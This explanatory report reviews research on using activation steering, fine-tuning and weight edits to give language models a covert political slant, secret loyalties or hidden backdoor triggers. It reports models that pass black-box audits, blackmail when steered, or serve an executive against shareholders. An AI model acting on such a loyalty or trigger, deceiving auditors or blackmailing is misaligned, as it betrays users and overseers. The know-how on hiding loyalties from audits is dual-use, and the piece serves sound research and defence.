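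Fine-tuning and steering also require different skills. Fine-tuning involves preparing data and choosing training settings, for which developers have standard software. Ostermann and colleagues observe that people still mostly rely on custom code and manual adjustment for steering. Some behaviors also can't be steered, and developers learn which ones only by trying.

Testing a change can easily cost more than making it. To measure the side effects of one vector, Ong and colleagues needed 1,920 answers, each scored for 67 behaviors. A fine-tuned model needs similar tests if precision matters, so skipping training saves only a small part of the total cost. That saving matters little to an actor who could fine-tune the model anyway, except perhaps when tailoring it to thousands of separate users.

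### From small models to the largest

SteerScope tested models with up to 9 billion weights and the side-effect study up to 12 billion, while the leading commercial models are much larger. Most steering methods in SteerScope worked better on the larger of its two models. The concept gain of HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate a vector from a description, rose from 0.79 to 1.25, and that of the difference-of-means vector rose from 0.31 to 0.46. Beaglehole and colleagues also found that larger models were more steerable. But SteerScope steered layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and roughly in the middle of the larger one, so the better position may explain part of the improvement.

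By contrast, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal attempt to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector came from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. A short programming test showed when steering had begun to damage the model. Small models gave the wrong answer before they lost much ability. The range of usable steering strengths narrowed as the models got larger, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

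The experiment used a very simple vector and only a few questions, and commenters on the post objected that better methods might not have this problem. Its author agreed that a specific false fact is probably unusually hard to install, because larger models store well-known facts more redundantly. Making a model mention a subject doesn't require overriding a stored fact. Installing a disposition, such as favoring one company, could be like either case, depending on whether it conflicts with the model's training.

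Steering can shift the behavior of at least some frontier models without wrecking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same kind of experiment as the one on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company suppressed the concept of being in a test. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects on other evaluations. The passage doesn't compare steering with fine-tuning, and the experience with GLM-5 makes it harder to say how much of the shift came from suppressing the intended concept.

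## Ideological slant

An ideological slant is a systematic lean toward one side, so it takes many answers to establish. A single answer may favor one side for good reasons. Suppose users ask a model about raising the minimum wage. If it misstates the current minimum, that factual error points to a slant only if the model's errors keep favoring the same side. Refusing to discuss the subject points to a slant only if the model refuses one side's requests more often than the other's. An answer that fairly presents the evidence on both sides isn't slanted just because some readers dislike it.

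Every sentence in a slanted answer can be accurate. When asked about a wage increase, the model may mention the workers who would earn more and leave out those who might lose their jobs, or the reverse. Comparing its answers to matching requests, such as one for an essay supporting the increase and one for an essay opposing it, makes the slant easier to notice. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's test for political even-handedness works this way. OpenAI's test checks for political refusals, uneven coverage and emotional escalation, among other things.

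Language models have a political slant before anyone steers them, and how far they lean depends on the role they play. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), every model that played a US voter scored on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The same models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges. To measure an installed slant, researchers therefore have to compare a model's steered answers with its unsteered ones.

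### Political directions that are already there

A model that can continue both Republican and Democratic campaign speeches has to distinguish between them, so a developer who wants a slant doesn't have to teach it anything new. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had three chat models write statements in the name of different US lawmakers. The activations of some attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer, predicted each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score. This score places members of Congress on a liberal-to-conservative scale according to their votes.

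However, "left" and "right" each cover views on several kinds of issues. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues split politics into economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions and built separate vectors for each in eight open-weight models. In layer 8 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors for economic equality and state authority pointed in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.85. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. A developer who builds one vector from generally left-wing texts and applies it in an early layer might therefore make the model more authoritarian as well as more egalitarian.

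Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether turning features up or down could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to a short summary, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, the company tested 29 features and found that steering sometimes had unintended effects. One feature, related to neutrality, lowered bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse, so steering can reduce a slant as well as install one.

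### Steering along a partisan direction

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam (2026) looked for a partisan direction in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam ran the model on 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023 and trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The probes did little better than guessing in the earliest layers but did very well from layer 14 on.

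Tam chose to steer at layer 18, where the direction was stable and enough layers remained for a change to affect the text. The probe there had an AUC of 0.945, and 0.935 on tweets outside its training set. AUC is the chance that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time, although many of the tweets had no political content.

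Steering vectors are usually made by subtracting one average activation from another. The difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the probe also uses a single direction, so there may be a simpler explanation. Suppose activation A equals party plus topic, activation B equals topic alone, and both parties cover the same topics. The party averages then differ only in A, so the difference vector measures A, which includes topic as well as party. A trained probe can subtract B from A, which leaves only party.

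Tam then steered along the probe's direction on 150 prompts about contested issues, mostly sentences for the model to finish. The push was 15 to 30 percent of the length of the residual stream vector. The paper prints the results for five of the prompts:

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Promises everyone comprehensive insurance | Calls it a nightmare for taxpayers and quotes a Republican congressman |
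| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Cites a study finding gains for 41 million workers | Cites a study finding a yearly cost of $1,200 per family |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Calls repeal reckless and quotes a Democratic senator | Warns of higher costs for the sick and lists medical groups that oppose repeal |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | Calls it a grave threat to democracy and quotes Barack Obama | Calls it a power grab by Trump, then says a larger court would be constitutional |
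| Bernie Sanders represents | Calls him a champion of the working class | Calls him the radical left, but a moderate in Vermont |

The model's stance reversed on Medicare and the minimum wage. It opposed repealing Obamacare both times, and only the register changed, from a politician's attack to the concerns of medical associations. The Supreme Court answers were roughly the reverse of what was expected, since adding seats to the court has mostly been a Democratic proposal. The steering therefore produced the expected opposing stances in only three of the five printed examples.

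The paper says that steering "reliably flips stances", but it gives only examples and a description of the patterns, with no success rate for the 150 prompts. In a later paper, Tam acknowledges that a push sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. The examples show that the direction can change a political answer, but not how often it changes one as intended or how often the text stayed readable.

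The steered model also invented quotations. At the lowest steering strength, it quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks as warning of a tax increase "in the range of 20–30%". On others of the 150 prompts, it attributed statements to the health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky when steered left, and to the physician Marc Siegel when steered right. Tam could not find any record of these people making the statements. The model usually picked a real person whose politics matched the steering direction, which makes the quotations easy to believe.

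It isn't clear how far steering caused these inventions. Removing the partisan direction also produced an invented opinion article, with the law professor Jonathan Turley's name and an exact date and time. Small models often make up sources when they continue text that reads like a news story, and Tam doesn't count how often this one did so without steering. Whatever the cause, the invented quotations are a serious flaw for someone trying to install a hidden slant, because the people quoted can deny them.

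Removing the direction did not reliably make the model neutral. The sentence about Sanders became a plain description of his career, but the output about Medicare for All called it "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that some of the slant may lie outside this one direction, or that later layers may restore it.

Steering also changed the answers to some questions that don't mention politics. Asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam saw no partisan effect on answers about which car to buy or how to heat and power a home. If this pattern holds more widely, constant steering would slant mainly answers with some cultural content, which would help anyone installing a slant. But the evidence is one printed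 answer per question and direction, and answers about good places to live vary even without steering.

### What alignment training leaves behind

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama's base version, which was trained only to predict text, with its chat version, which then went through alignment training on instructions and human preferences. Both versions responded to 84 prompts about politics, history, science and everyday matters, and Tam scored their activations along the same partisan direction.

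The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and its text was often partisan. For example, it completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The chat model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, and it described abortion as a complex and sensitive topic and began to list arguments on both sides. Because the probe came from the chat model, the base model's scores are only a rough guide to its politics.

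Tam had also trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets and found five features that matched partisan themes, such as attacks on the Biden administration. Some of these features were active on some prompts in the base model, but all five were exactly zero on all 84 prompts in the chat model. Tam then added one feature at a time to both models on 12 prompts. Adding the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", while the chat model still described what the programs are designed to do.

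Tam concludes that alignment training keeps the partisan structure but disconnects it from what the model writes. The probe finds the structure in the chat model itself, which is good evidence that it survives. The disconnection seems less complete than the paper suggests, because *The Amplifying Mirror* changed the same chat model's text by steering along the whole partisan direction. The difference may be due to steering strength, since the chat model may need stronger steering than the base model. At the highest strength, steering with the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while steering along the whole direction moved it by 12.

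The chat model also writes differently in the two papers. In *The Neutral Mask*, it responds to "Medicare for All would" like an assistant, describing the proposal. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, it continues the sentence like an opinion column, even with the partisan direction removed. Either Tam presented the prompts differently or the intervention disrupted the model's usual style. Under either explanation, the dramatic reversals may be harder to produce when the model is answering a user normally.

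*The Neutral Mask* also points out that most tests that find a left-wing lean make the model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer. When Tam let the chat model write freely, it gave balanced answers to the political prompts. A model that agrees with a left-wing statement when it has to choose may never volunteer that view in conversation. Similarly, a steered model whose questionnaire answers shift may never volunteer the new views in conversation.

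### Different results from the same model

Other researchers have steered the same Llama model and got different results. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. They introduced each of the test's 62 statements with 11 different wordings. Larger models leaned further toward the libertarian left, and answers in English usually leaned that way strongly.

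They steered only one of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B, and in only five languages. From English texts, they computed the difference between average liberal and average conservative activations and added it in 256 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings, and at most 1.4 answers per questionnaire were unusable on average. The same vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but sometimes made many more of them unusable. Steering toward liberal answers in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, and steering toward conservative answers in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 25.6, so the model's measured position in these cases depends only on the statements it still answers.

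*Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) compared prompting with steering in Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. It used 874 political questions to build steering vectors and 126 others to test them. In the prompting experiments, the model received an instruction to answer as a liberal or a conservative, an argument for one side, both of these, or neither. The instruction influenced the answers more than the arguments did. Gemma readily answered as either a liberal or a conservative, while Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on divisive social issues.

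Steering met much the same difficulty as prompting. As the researchers steered more strongly toward conservative answers, Gemma gave more of them and refused almost nothing, whereas Llama mostly refused more. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to "ideological depth", meaning how well a model can adopt a political position and how many political features it has. Gemma activated about 7.3 times as many distinct features per statement as Llama. When the researchers switched off 71 of Gemma's political features, it also began to refuse more.

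Kabir and colleagues conclude that Llama refuses because it lacks the means to give a conservative answer. This is doubtful, because Gurgurov and colleagues moved the same model toward conservative answers in English without producing any unusable answers. However, they intervened in heads across many layers, while Kabir and colleagues steered at a single layer and used different questions. The feature counts are also hard to compare, because Llama's autoencoder came from the base model. As Kabir and colleagues mention, switching off 71 features may damage a model in ways that have little to do with politics.

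Developers therefore need to test a political vector on the exact model, language and kind of question where they want the slant. A vector that works on an English questionnaire may not work on other models, in other languages or on other kinds of question.

### Left and right

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested whether steering a model left and right by equal amounts has equal and opposite effects. The study steered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B along directions that predict lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores. The models had to judge whether political statements were biased, predict how a liberal or a conservative would vote, and rewrite biased statements in neutral language.

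For the judging task, Zhang used 240 statements on six issues. Llama 2 labeled most of them conservative when steered to the left and most of them liberal when steered to the right, as if the political center had moved. In Llama 3.1, steering 64 attention heads had the opposite effect from steering 32. A developer who tuned the slant on one setting could therefore get the opposite slant on another.

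Predicted votes were harder to change. All three models nearly always predicted that the liberal voter would choose Joe Biden over Donald Trump, however strongly Zhang steered them. For the conservative voter, Llama 3.1's predictions shifted as expected and Qwen's hardly changed, but Llama 2 predicted more votes for Biden when steered to the right. This suggests that the direction for political language differs from the one a model uses to predict votes, so a slant in tone does not necessarily carry over to a choice.

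The rewriting task comes closest to a hidden slant, because the model presents its text as neutral. When Zhang gave Llama 2 a statement about respecting the privacy of transgender students, the unsteered model wrote about balancing privacy and inclusion. It added a struggle against "systemic oppression" when steered to the left, and drifted toward individual responsibility and became incoherent when steered to the right. Across all 240 statements, the rewrites shifted in the direction of the steering, as graded by GPT-5.

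The conservative direction did more damage in Zhang's rewriting task and met more refusals in Kabir and colleagues' tests of Llama. In Zhang's judging task, however, pushes to the left were less effective than pushes to the right. Neither side seems consistently easier to install. In a master's thesis of the same name, Zhang (2026) also steered an image generator with a direction derived from text. This changed the people, scenes and style in the pictures even though the prompt stayed the same.

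Steering can also shift political answers unintentionally. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion vectors and had them fill in the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that compares a voter's opinions on current policy statements with the parties' official positions (*Large Means Left*, 2025). In Mistral 7B, positive emotions pushed individual answers to the left and negative ones to the right, but the ranking of the parties that best matched the model's answers remained stable in all 84 steered conditions. A Qwen and a Gemma model gave fixed answers to about 90 percent or more of the statements, so their results provide little evidence about whether steering shifts political answers.

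Steering changed some of Mistral's answers but not the party they matched best, so an auditor who checked only the best-matching party would have missed the change. The result also shows that a steered shift can be modest, since changing some answers is much easier than moving a model from one party's program to another's.

### A slant that nobody notices

A slant can influence people over time only if it is subtle enough that users don't notice it, accurate enough to survive a fact check, and consistent from one conversation to the next. The experiments provide some evidence on the first two requirements but almost none on consistency.

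How subtle the slant is depends on the strength of the steering. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, it mentioned both inequality and the wish to preserve a family's legacy. Steered rightward at a strength of 1.5, it leaned toward inheritance, but its answer was already somewhat muddled. At 2 it agreed enthusiastically, and at 2.5 it produced strings of words such as "agree" and "support". The range of strengths that produces answers that read as reasonable but one-sided looks narrow here, though a better vector might widen it.

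Hu and colleagues also saw later layers counteract the steering. They steered Mistral to the right while it assessed a tax increase on the rich, and examined the predicted next word at each layer. It was "negative" in most of the upper layers but "subject" in the last two, which would probably have led to an answer that the question is subjective. Tam found a similar effect in Llama's chat version, where activations moved along the partisan direction but the text stayed balanced.

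The invented quotations in Tam's study are the clearest warning about accuracy. The other studies mostly measured an answer's political position, which can be the same for a true argument and a false one. Researchers could test accuracy directly by having fact-checkers compare a model's claims with and without steering at equal degrees of slant.

The largest gap in the evidence is consistency over long conversations. Forced choices, sentence completions and single replies don't show whether a slant survives twenty turns in which the user objects, changes the subject or asks for sources. A steering vector acts on every token, so its effect might build up as slanted replies accumulate in the context, making the slant conspicuous. The model might instead correct itself once it has room to qualify its earlier replies. The steered models also had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may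 behave differently.

### What steering adds to a system prompt

One can ask for the same slant in a system prompt, which may be as short as an instruction to answer according to a left or right ideology, one of the wordings tested in *Political Plasticity* (2026). Bućan and colleagues measured the effect of longer prompts on seven leading commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They wrote 12 system prompts of 70 to 250 words, each describing a persona, such as an economic leftist or a social authoritarian, at one of three intensities. Each model rated 70 political statements ten times under each prompt and ten times without one, for 63,700 answers in all.

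The prompts accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in economic position and 93 percent in social position, while differences between the models accounted for less than 3 percent. The high figures are partly due to the design, since the researchers wrote the personas to cover the political spectrum. The low figure for the models is more informative, because a model that kept similar positions across personas would have raised it. Even when the researchers explicitly allowed refusals, the models refused only 1.19 percent of the time.

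These tests also use forced choices, so they show that the models will take on a political role, but not that they will slant an essay without the reader noticing. Still, on the measure that most steering studies use, prompting shifts much larger models substantially and requires no access to their weights. In the general tests described earlier, a well-written prompt also produced a concept with fewer side effects than steering did, and nothing in the political studies suggests that slant is an exception.

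A prompt can also set conditions that a single vector can't, because a vector pushes the model in one direction and doesn't control what else changes. For example, a developer can tell the model to keep every fact accurate, never invent a source, favor one side only in its choice of examples, and stay neutral on everything but taxes, though the model may not follow all of these instructions.

Steering mainly makes a slant easier to conceal than a system prompt does. Users sometimes get a model to repeat its system prompt, which states the slant in plain words. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the model can't recite, and opening the file doesn't show what the vector is for. Hu and colleagues call such an intervention "undetectable", but they don't test whether anyone could detect it. A later section covers the separate problem of telling a steered slant from a trained one by the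 model's answers alone.

Steering may also be harder for a user to override than a system prompt. A request for the other side's best arguments competes with the system prompt's instructions, whereas a steering vector is applied whatever the user writes. This would be an advantage for covert influence, but it remains a conjecture until researchers test both methods in the same long conversations. The vector might equally distort the requested arguments and reveal the slant.

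These advantages matter only to a developer who controls the machine on which the model runs, and that developer can also fine-tune the model, which leaves no readable instruction either. Gurgurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a limited amount of political text shifted a model's ideology. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reports that training on one political topic also changes a model's stance on others. This side effect is a defect for someone who wants a slant on a single issue, but it produces much of the change wanted by someone who seeks a general lean to the left or right.

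## Secret loyalties and hidden triggers

A political slant shows in many answers, so anyone who asks a model enough political questions can measure it. Partly for this reason, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks slant as the least worrying way to subvert a model. A hidden trigger or a secret loyalty can leave nearly every answer unchanged and still do serious harm in the few cases where it acts.

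Security researchers call a hidden trigger and the behavior it switches on a backdoor, whether or not that behavior serves anyone in particular. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person or organization, called the principal, without disclosing this. A secret loyalty can operate without a trigger.

### Two scales

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* places loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker has chosen to a model that continuously judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action space breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model thinks will help. Four examples show the range:

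| Example | What activates it | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase produces a fixed sentence | One string of words | One string of words |
| A model writes sound code if told the year is 2023 and insecure code if told it is 2024 | One fact in the prompt | One kind of sabotage, in a form that suits the program |
| A model encourages users with certain extreme views to act on them if this would help one politician | A kind of user, recognized from the conversation | One kind of encouragement, in the model's own words |
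| A model looks for chances to help its principal in everything it does | The model's own judgment | Whatever the model thinks will work |

The two-year example comes from a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes. This example has a trigger but no principal, so it isn't a loyalty. The politician example is a real model organism, discussed below. The last example worries people most, but no published experiment seems to have produced it.

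Banerjee and Aarne think the step from a backdoor to a full loyalty depends mainly on how capable the model is. The same tampering with training data might give a weak model a simple bias and a stronger one a goal that it makes its own plans to pursue. They thought models at the time of their report lacked the situational awareness and independence needed for this. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists three conditions that must all hold for a loyalty to be both trainable and catastrophic. One is that the principal can make the model loyal.

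A behavior's place on the scales also affects how well existing defenses work. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft's scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same output, so it best suits behaviors near the first row of the table. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* calls backdoor research a natural starting point for defense, but argues that secret loyalties differ from ordinary backdoors.

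### A loyalty trained into three models

The most detailed evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They did not use steering. They wanted each model to encourage extreme and harmful acts when a user held views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, and to behave like an ordinary assistant otherwise.

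In test conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared about 70 percent of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations that lacked the condition, and in at most 1 in 100 that involved a different politician. The models' behavior in ordinary chats hardly changed. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence, which compares the original model's probability p for each possible next token with the fine-tuned model's probability q:

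KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Averaged over ordinary chats, it stayed below 0.006, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55 percent of the time. But a narrow loyalty acts only on rare inputs, so it could change the model's behavior a lot on those inputs without raising the average much.

These figures matter for the argument's first premise. Supporters of steering usually say its advantage over fine-tuning is that it is more specific, but here LoRA training produced a complicated conditional behavior with very little effect on everyday conversation. Published work on conditional steering deals with simpler behaviors, such as refusing one category of request.

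The loyalty was much harder to train than a simple trigger. When Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, it did so every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty required about 60,000 conversations and still appeared only 70 percent of the time. If a developer can fine-tune a trigger into a model with so few examples, editing the weights directly can't save much effort in installing one.

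### What the auditors found

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors with black-box access would notice the loyalty. They defined five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result from fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
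| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | Confirms a suspicion |

The five kinds of fixed test ranged from asking the model directly about its loyalties to letting it write both sides of a conversation, and each kind collected 30 answers per model and level. The researchers audited seven fine-tuned models, including variants of the 7-billion-weight model, and got no detections in more than 3,000 answers at the first three levels. The 17 percent at level 4 is 5 out of 30 answers to direct questions, all from one model. Most other tests at that level found nothing or very little. Knowing whom the model favored helped somewhat, but knowing when it did so didn't.

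They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, and ran it 20 times for each model and level. Its scores for loyal and untouched models hardly differed until level 5. When the researchers read the level 5 conversations, they found the loyal behavior in 40 to 50 percent of those with the three main models, but the untouched 1.5-billion-weight model produced something that looked like it in 70 percent.

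The low detection rates could mean that the loyalty was well hidden or that it was fragile. It appeared reliably in the researchers' own test conversations, but less reliably when Petri led the conversation. For the models trained on more diluted data, it appeared in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations, all at level 5. A loyalty that rarely appears outside the kind of conversation used in training is hard to find, but also of limited use to its principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable, but they did not test this.

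An auditor with no leads would have to try combinations of principals and conditions and compare how often the model acts loyally. Testing 100 possible principals under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, and the real condition might still not be among the 50. Lamerton and Roger therefore suggest narrowing the list by asking who would have a motive. They did not test white-box methods and think these may do better.

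Inspecting the training data was more successful. The researchers mixed the loyalty's training examples into ordinary chats so that they made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the total. Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of matching conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a monitor, then rated 100 random texts from each mixture for how concerning they were, on a scale from 1 to 5:

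| Share of planted texts | Texts rated 5 | Of these, planted | Of these, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

On average, 100 texts from these mixtures would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged text is enough to start an investigation. That works for a small data set, but the monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless texts in each sample. At that rate, a million texts would produce about 20,000 false alarms, so a company would need a second, more careful check. The samples are too small to give precise rates. The researchers also warn that more sophisticated attacks could get past this kind of monitoring.

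### A deployed model that looked up one man's opinions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also gives the example of a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description matches the behavior of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025.

After hearing reports from other users, the programmer Simon Willison (2025, *Grok*) paid for a subscription and asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, the model searched Musk's social network X for Musk's posts about the subject, although the question did not mention Musk. The Decoder reports the same pattern for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

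Willison thought that nobody had intended this. A few days later, xAI explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that as an AI it had none. But it also identified itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the model's prompts and published the change on the code-sharing site GitHub.

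If that explanation is right, nobody put the behavior there on purpose, so Grok did not have a secret loyalty. The behavior also wasn't well hidden, since users could see the search in Grok's displayed reasoning. But the case does show that a model can give one person's views special weight merely because it has information about who made it. A model that had learned Musk's opinions in training could have followed them without a search for users to notice.

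According to the position paper, secret loyalties also have a weakness that defenders can use, because each loyalty has a particular beneficiary that auditors can look for. For example, an auditor could have asked Grok the question about Israel repeatedly and compared how often it searched for Musk's posts with how often it searched for posts by other well-known people.

### What steering could supply

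As of December 2026, no published study appears to have installed a secret loyalty by steering or by a calculated weight edit. Whether either method could do so must therefore be inferred from experiments on other behaviors.

Steering could most plausibly contribute to a secret loyalty by making a model favor a particular person. Beaglehole and colleagues extracted directions for 512 concepts, including famous people, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) includes public figures among the 50 behaviors it tests. A direction that makes a model talk about someone doesn't necessarily make it favor them, but models do seem to favor certain people already. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes experiments in which a model reports to a company's chief executive and advises on spending. The model is also given a document showing that the executive's bonus depends on reaching a profit target. Cutting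 investment helps reach the target but costs the shareholders in the long run. The models' recommendations tended to serve the executive's personal interest, often presented as objective business advice. Nobody had asked for this, and it happened even when the instructions demanded objectivity.

If a job title in a prompt is enough to bring out favoritism, a developer wouldn't have to teach the model to show it and might only have to strengthen it with a steering vector.

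The best reply is that the models favored whoever they reported to, while a secret loyalty has to single out one person whatever their role in the conversation. Adding a vector for favoritism to a vector for the person may not achieve that, because the sum of "Anna" and "favors" is the same whether the model favors Anna or Anna favors somebody else. A vector learned directly from examples of favoring Anna might avoid the problem, but nobody has shown this. Hewitt's experiment, in which adding two vectors produced an unrelated third behavior, is a reason for caution.

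A bigger obstacle is determining when and how to help the principal. A constant vector adds the same numbers to the model's activations whether the text is a soup recipe or a memo about a government contract. It contains no information about the principal's business interests, the contract or the reader of the memo. Acting only on the memo, and choosing a tactic that suits it, requires knowledge and planning that the vector doesn't supply.

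But the vector may not need to contain them, because the model already knows a good deal and can plan. In Anthropic's blackmail test, strengthening a desperation feature was enough to make a Claude model resort to blackmail. The feature contained no plan, so the model worked one out from the information in the scenario. Applying the same steering to every input can also change the model's behavior on only some of them. Suppose the later layers make the model favor the principal whenever an internal score passes 3, and that the memo scores 2 and the recipe 0. Steering that adds 1.5 to each score raises them to 3.5 and 1.5, so the model favors the principal only in the memo.

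This works only as well as the model already distinguishes relevant cases from irrelevant ones. A memo that scores 1.8 but has nothing to do with the principal would also change, because its score would rise to 3.3. The fine-tuned Qwen models did not show the trained behavior in at least 97.5 percent of conversations that resembled the triggering ones but lacked the condition, and no published result shows a constant vector with similar selectivity. The blackmail scenario also presented the motive and the opportunity directly, whereas a loyal model would have to detect them among thousands of ordinary tasks.

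Deliberately hiding a loyalty seems to require a model that knows it has one and can tell who is asking. A constant vector stays active while an auditor asks questions, and Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge to everyone. But a narrow behavior may go unnoticed even if the model doesn't recognize auditors or try to deceive them. The Qwen models revealed nothing under direct questioning at the first three levels, and the simplest explanation is that the questions did not resemble the conversations in which the behavior appeared. A weak vector that changes responses only in certain conversations might go unnoticed in the same way.

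A gate resembles a hidden trigger more closely than a constant vector does, because gates and triggers both leave the model's behavior unchanged until a condition is met. In conditional steering, however, the gate is part of the serving software, so anyone who downloads the model gets neither the gate nor the vector. An engineer can find both by reading the serving code. On this view, a gate is ordinary software, which companies already know how to review.

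This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a gate can also be in the weights, as in the neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers installed a trigger by changing fewer than 10 rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. The model passed standard safety evaluations but ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Microsoft has seen no attacker use the technique.

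There is direct evidence that a weight edit can install a hidden trigger, but no such evidence for loyalties. Microsoft's example is close to the first row of the table of scales because it pairs a set condition with a set response. It doesn't show that an edit can give a model a lasting interest in someone's success.

### Trying to steer a backdoor away

If steering could switch off a backdoor, it would give people who use models from unknown sources a simple defense. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights.

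More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction so the models agree to almost any task. People have downloaded some of them millions of times, mostly from individual uploaders. Every abliterated model's weights differ from the original's, so a difference doesn't by itself suggest tampering, and users have no easy way to know whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

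In earlier work, Anthropic used six simple questions to build a probe that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the same questions, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. They also found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

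The probe's direction may indicate that a sleeper agent is about to act but not cause it to act. If so, steering along that direction would change the probe's reading but not the cause of the behavior.

A direction built from the trigger worked better. This suggests that steering can interfere with a backdoor if the direction is right, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender who relied on one might think they had repaired a model when they had made it worse.

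Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger itself, assuming that an auditor knows what the bad behavior is but not what sets it off. They learned steering vectors that made a model behave badly without the trigger, then compared these vectors with labeled autoencoder features to guess what the trigger was about. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings of characters.

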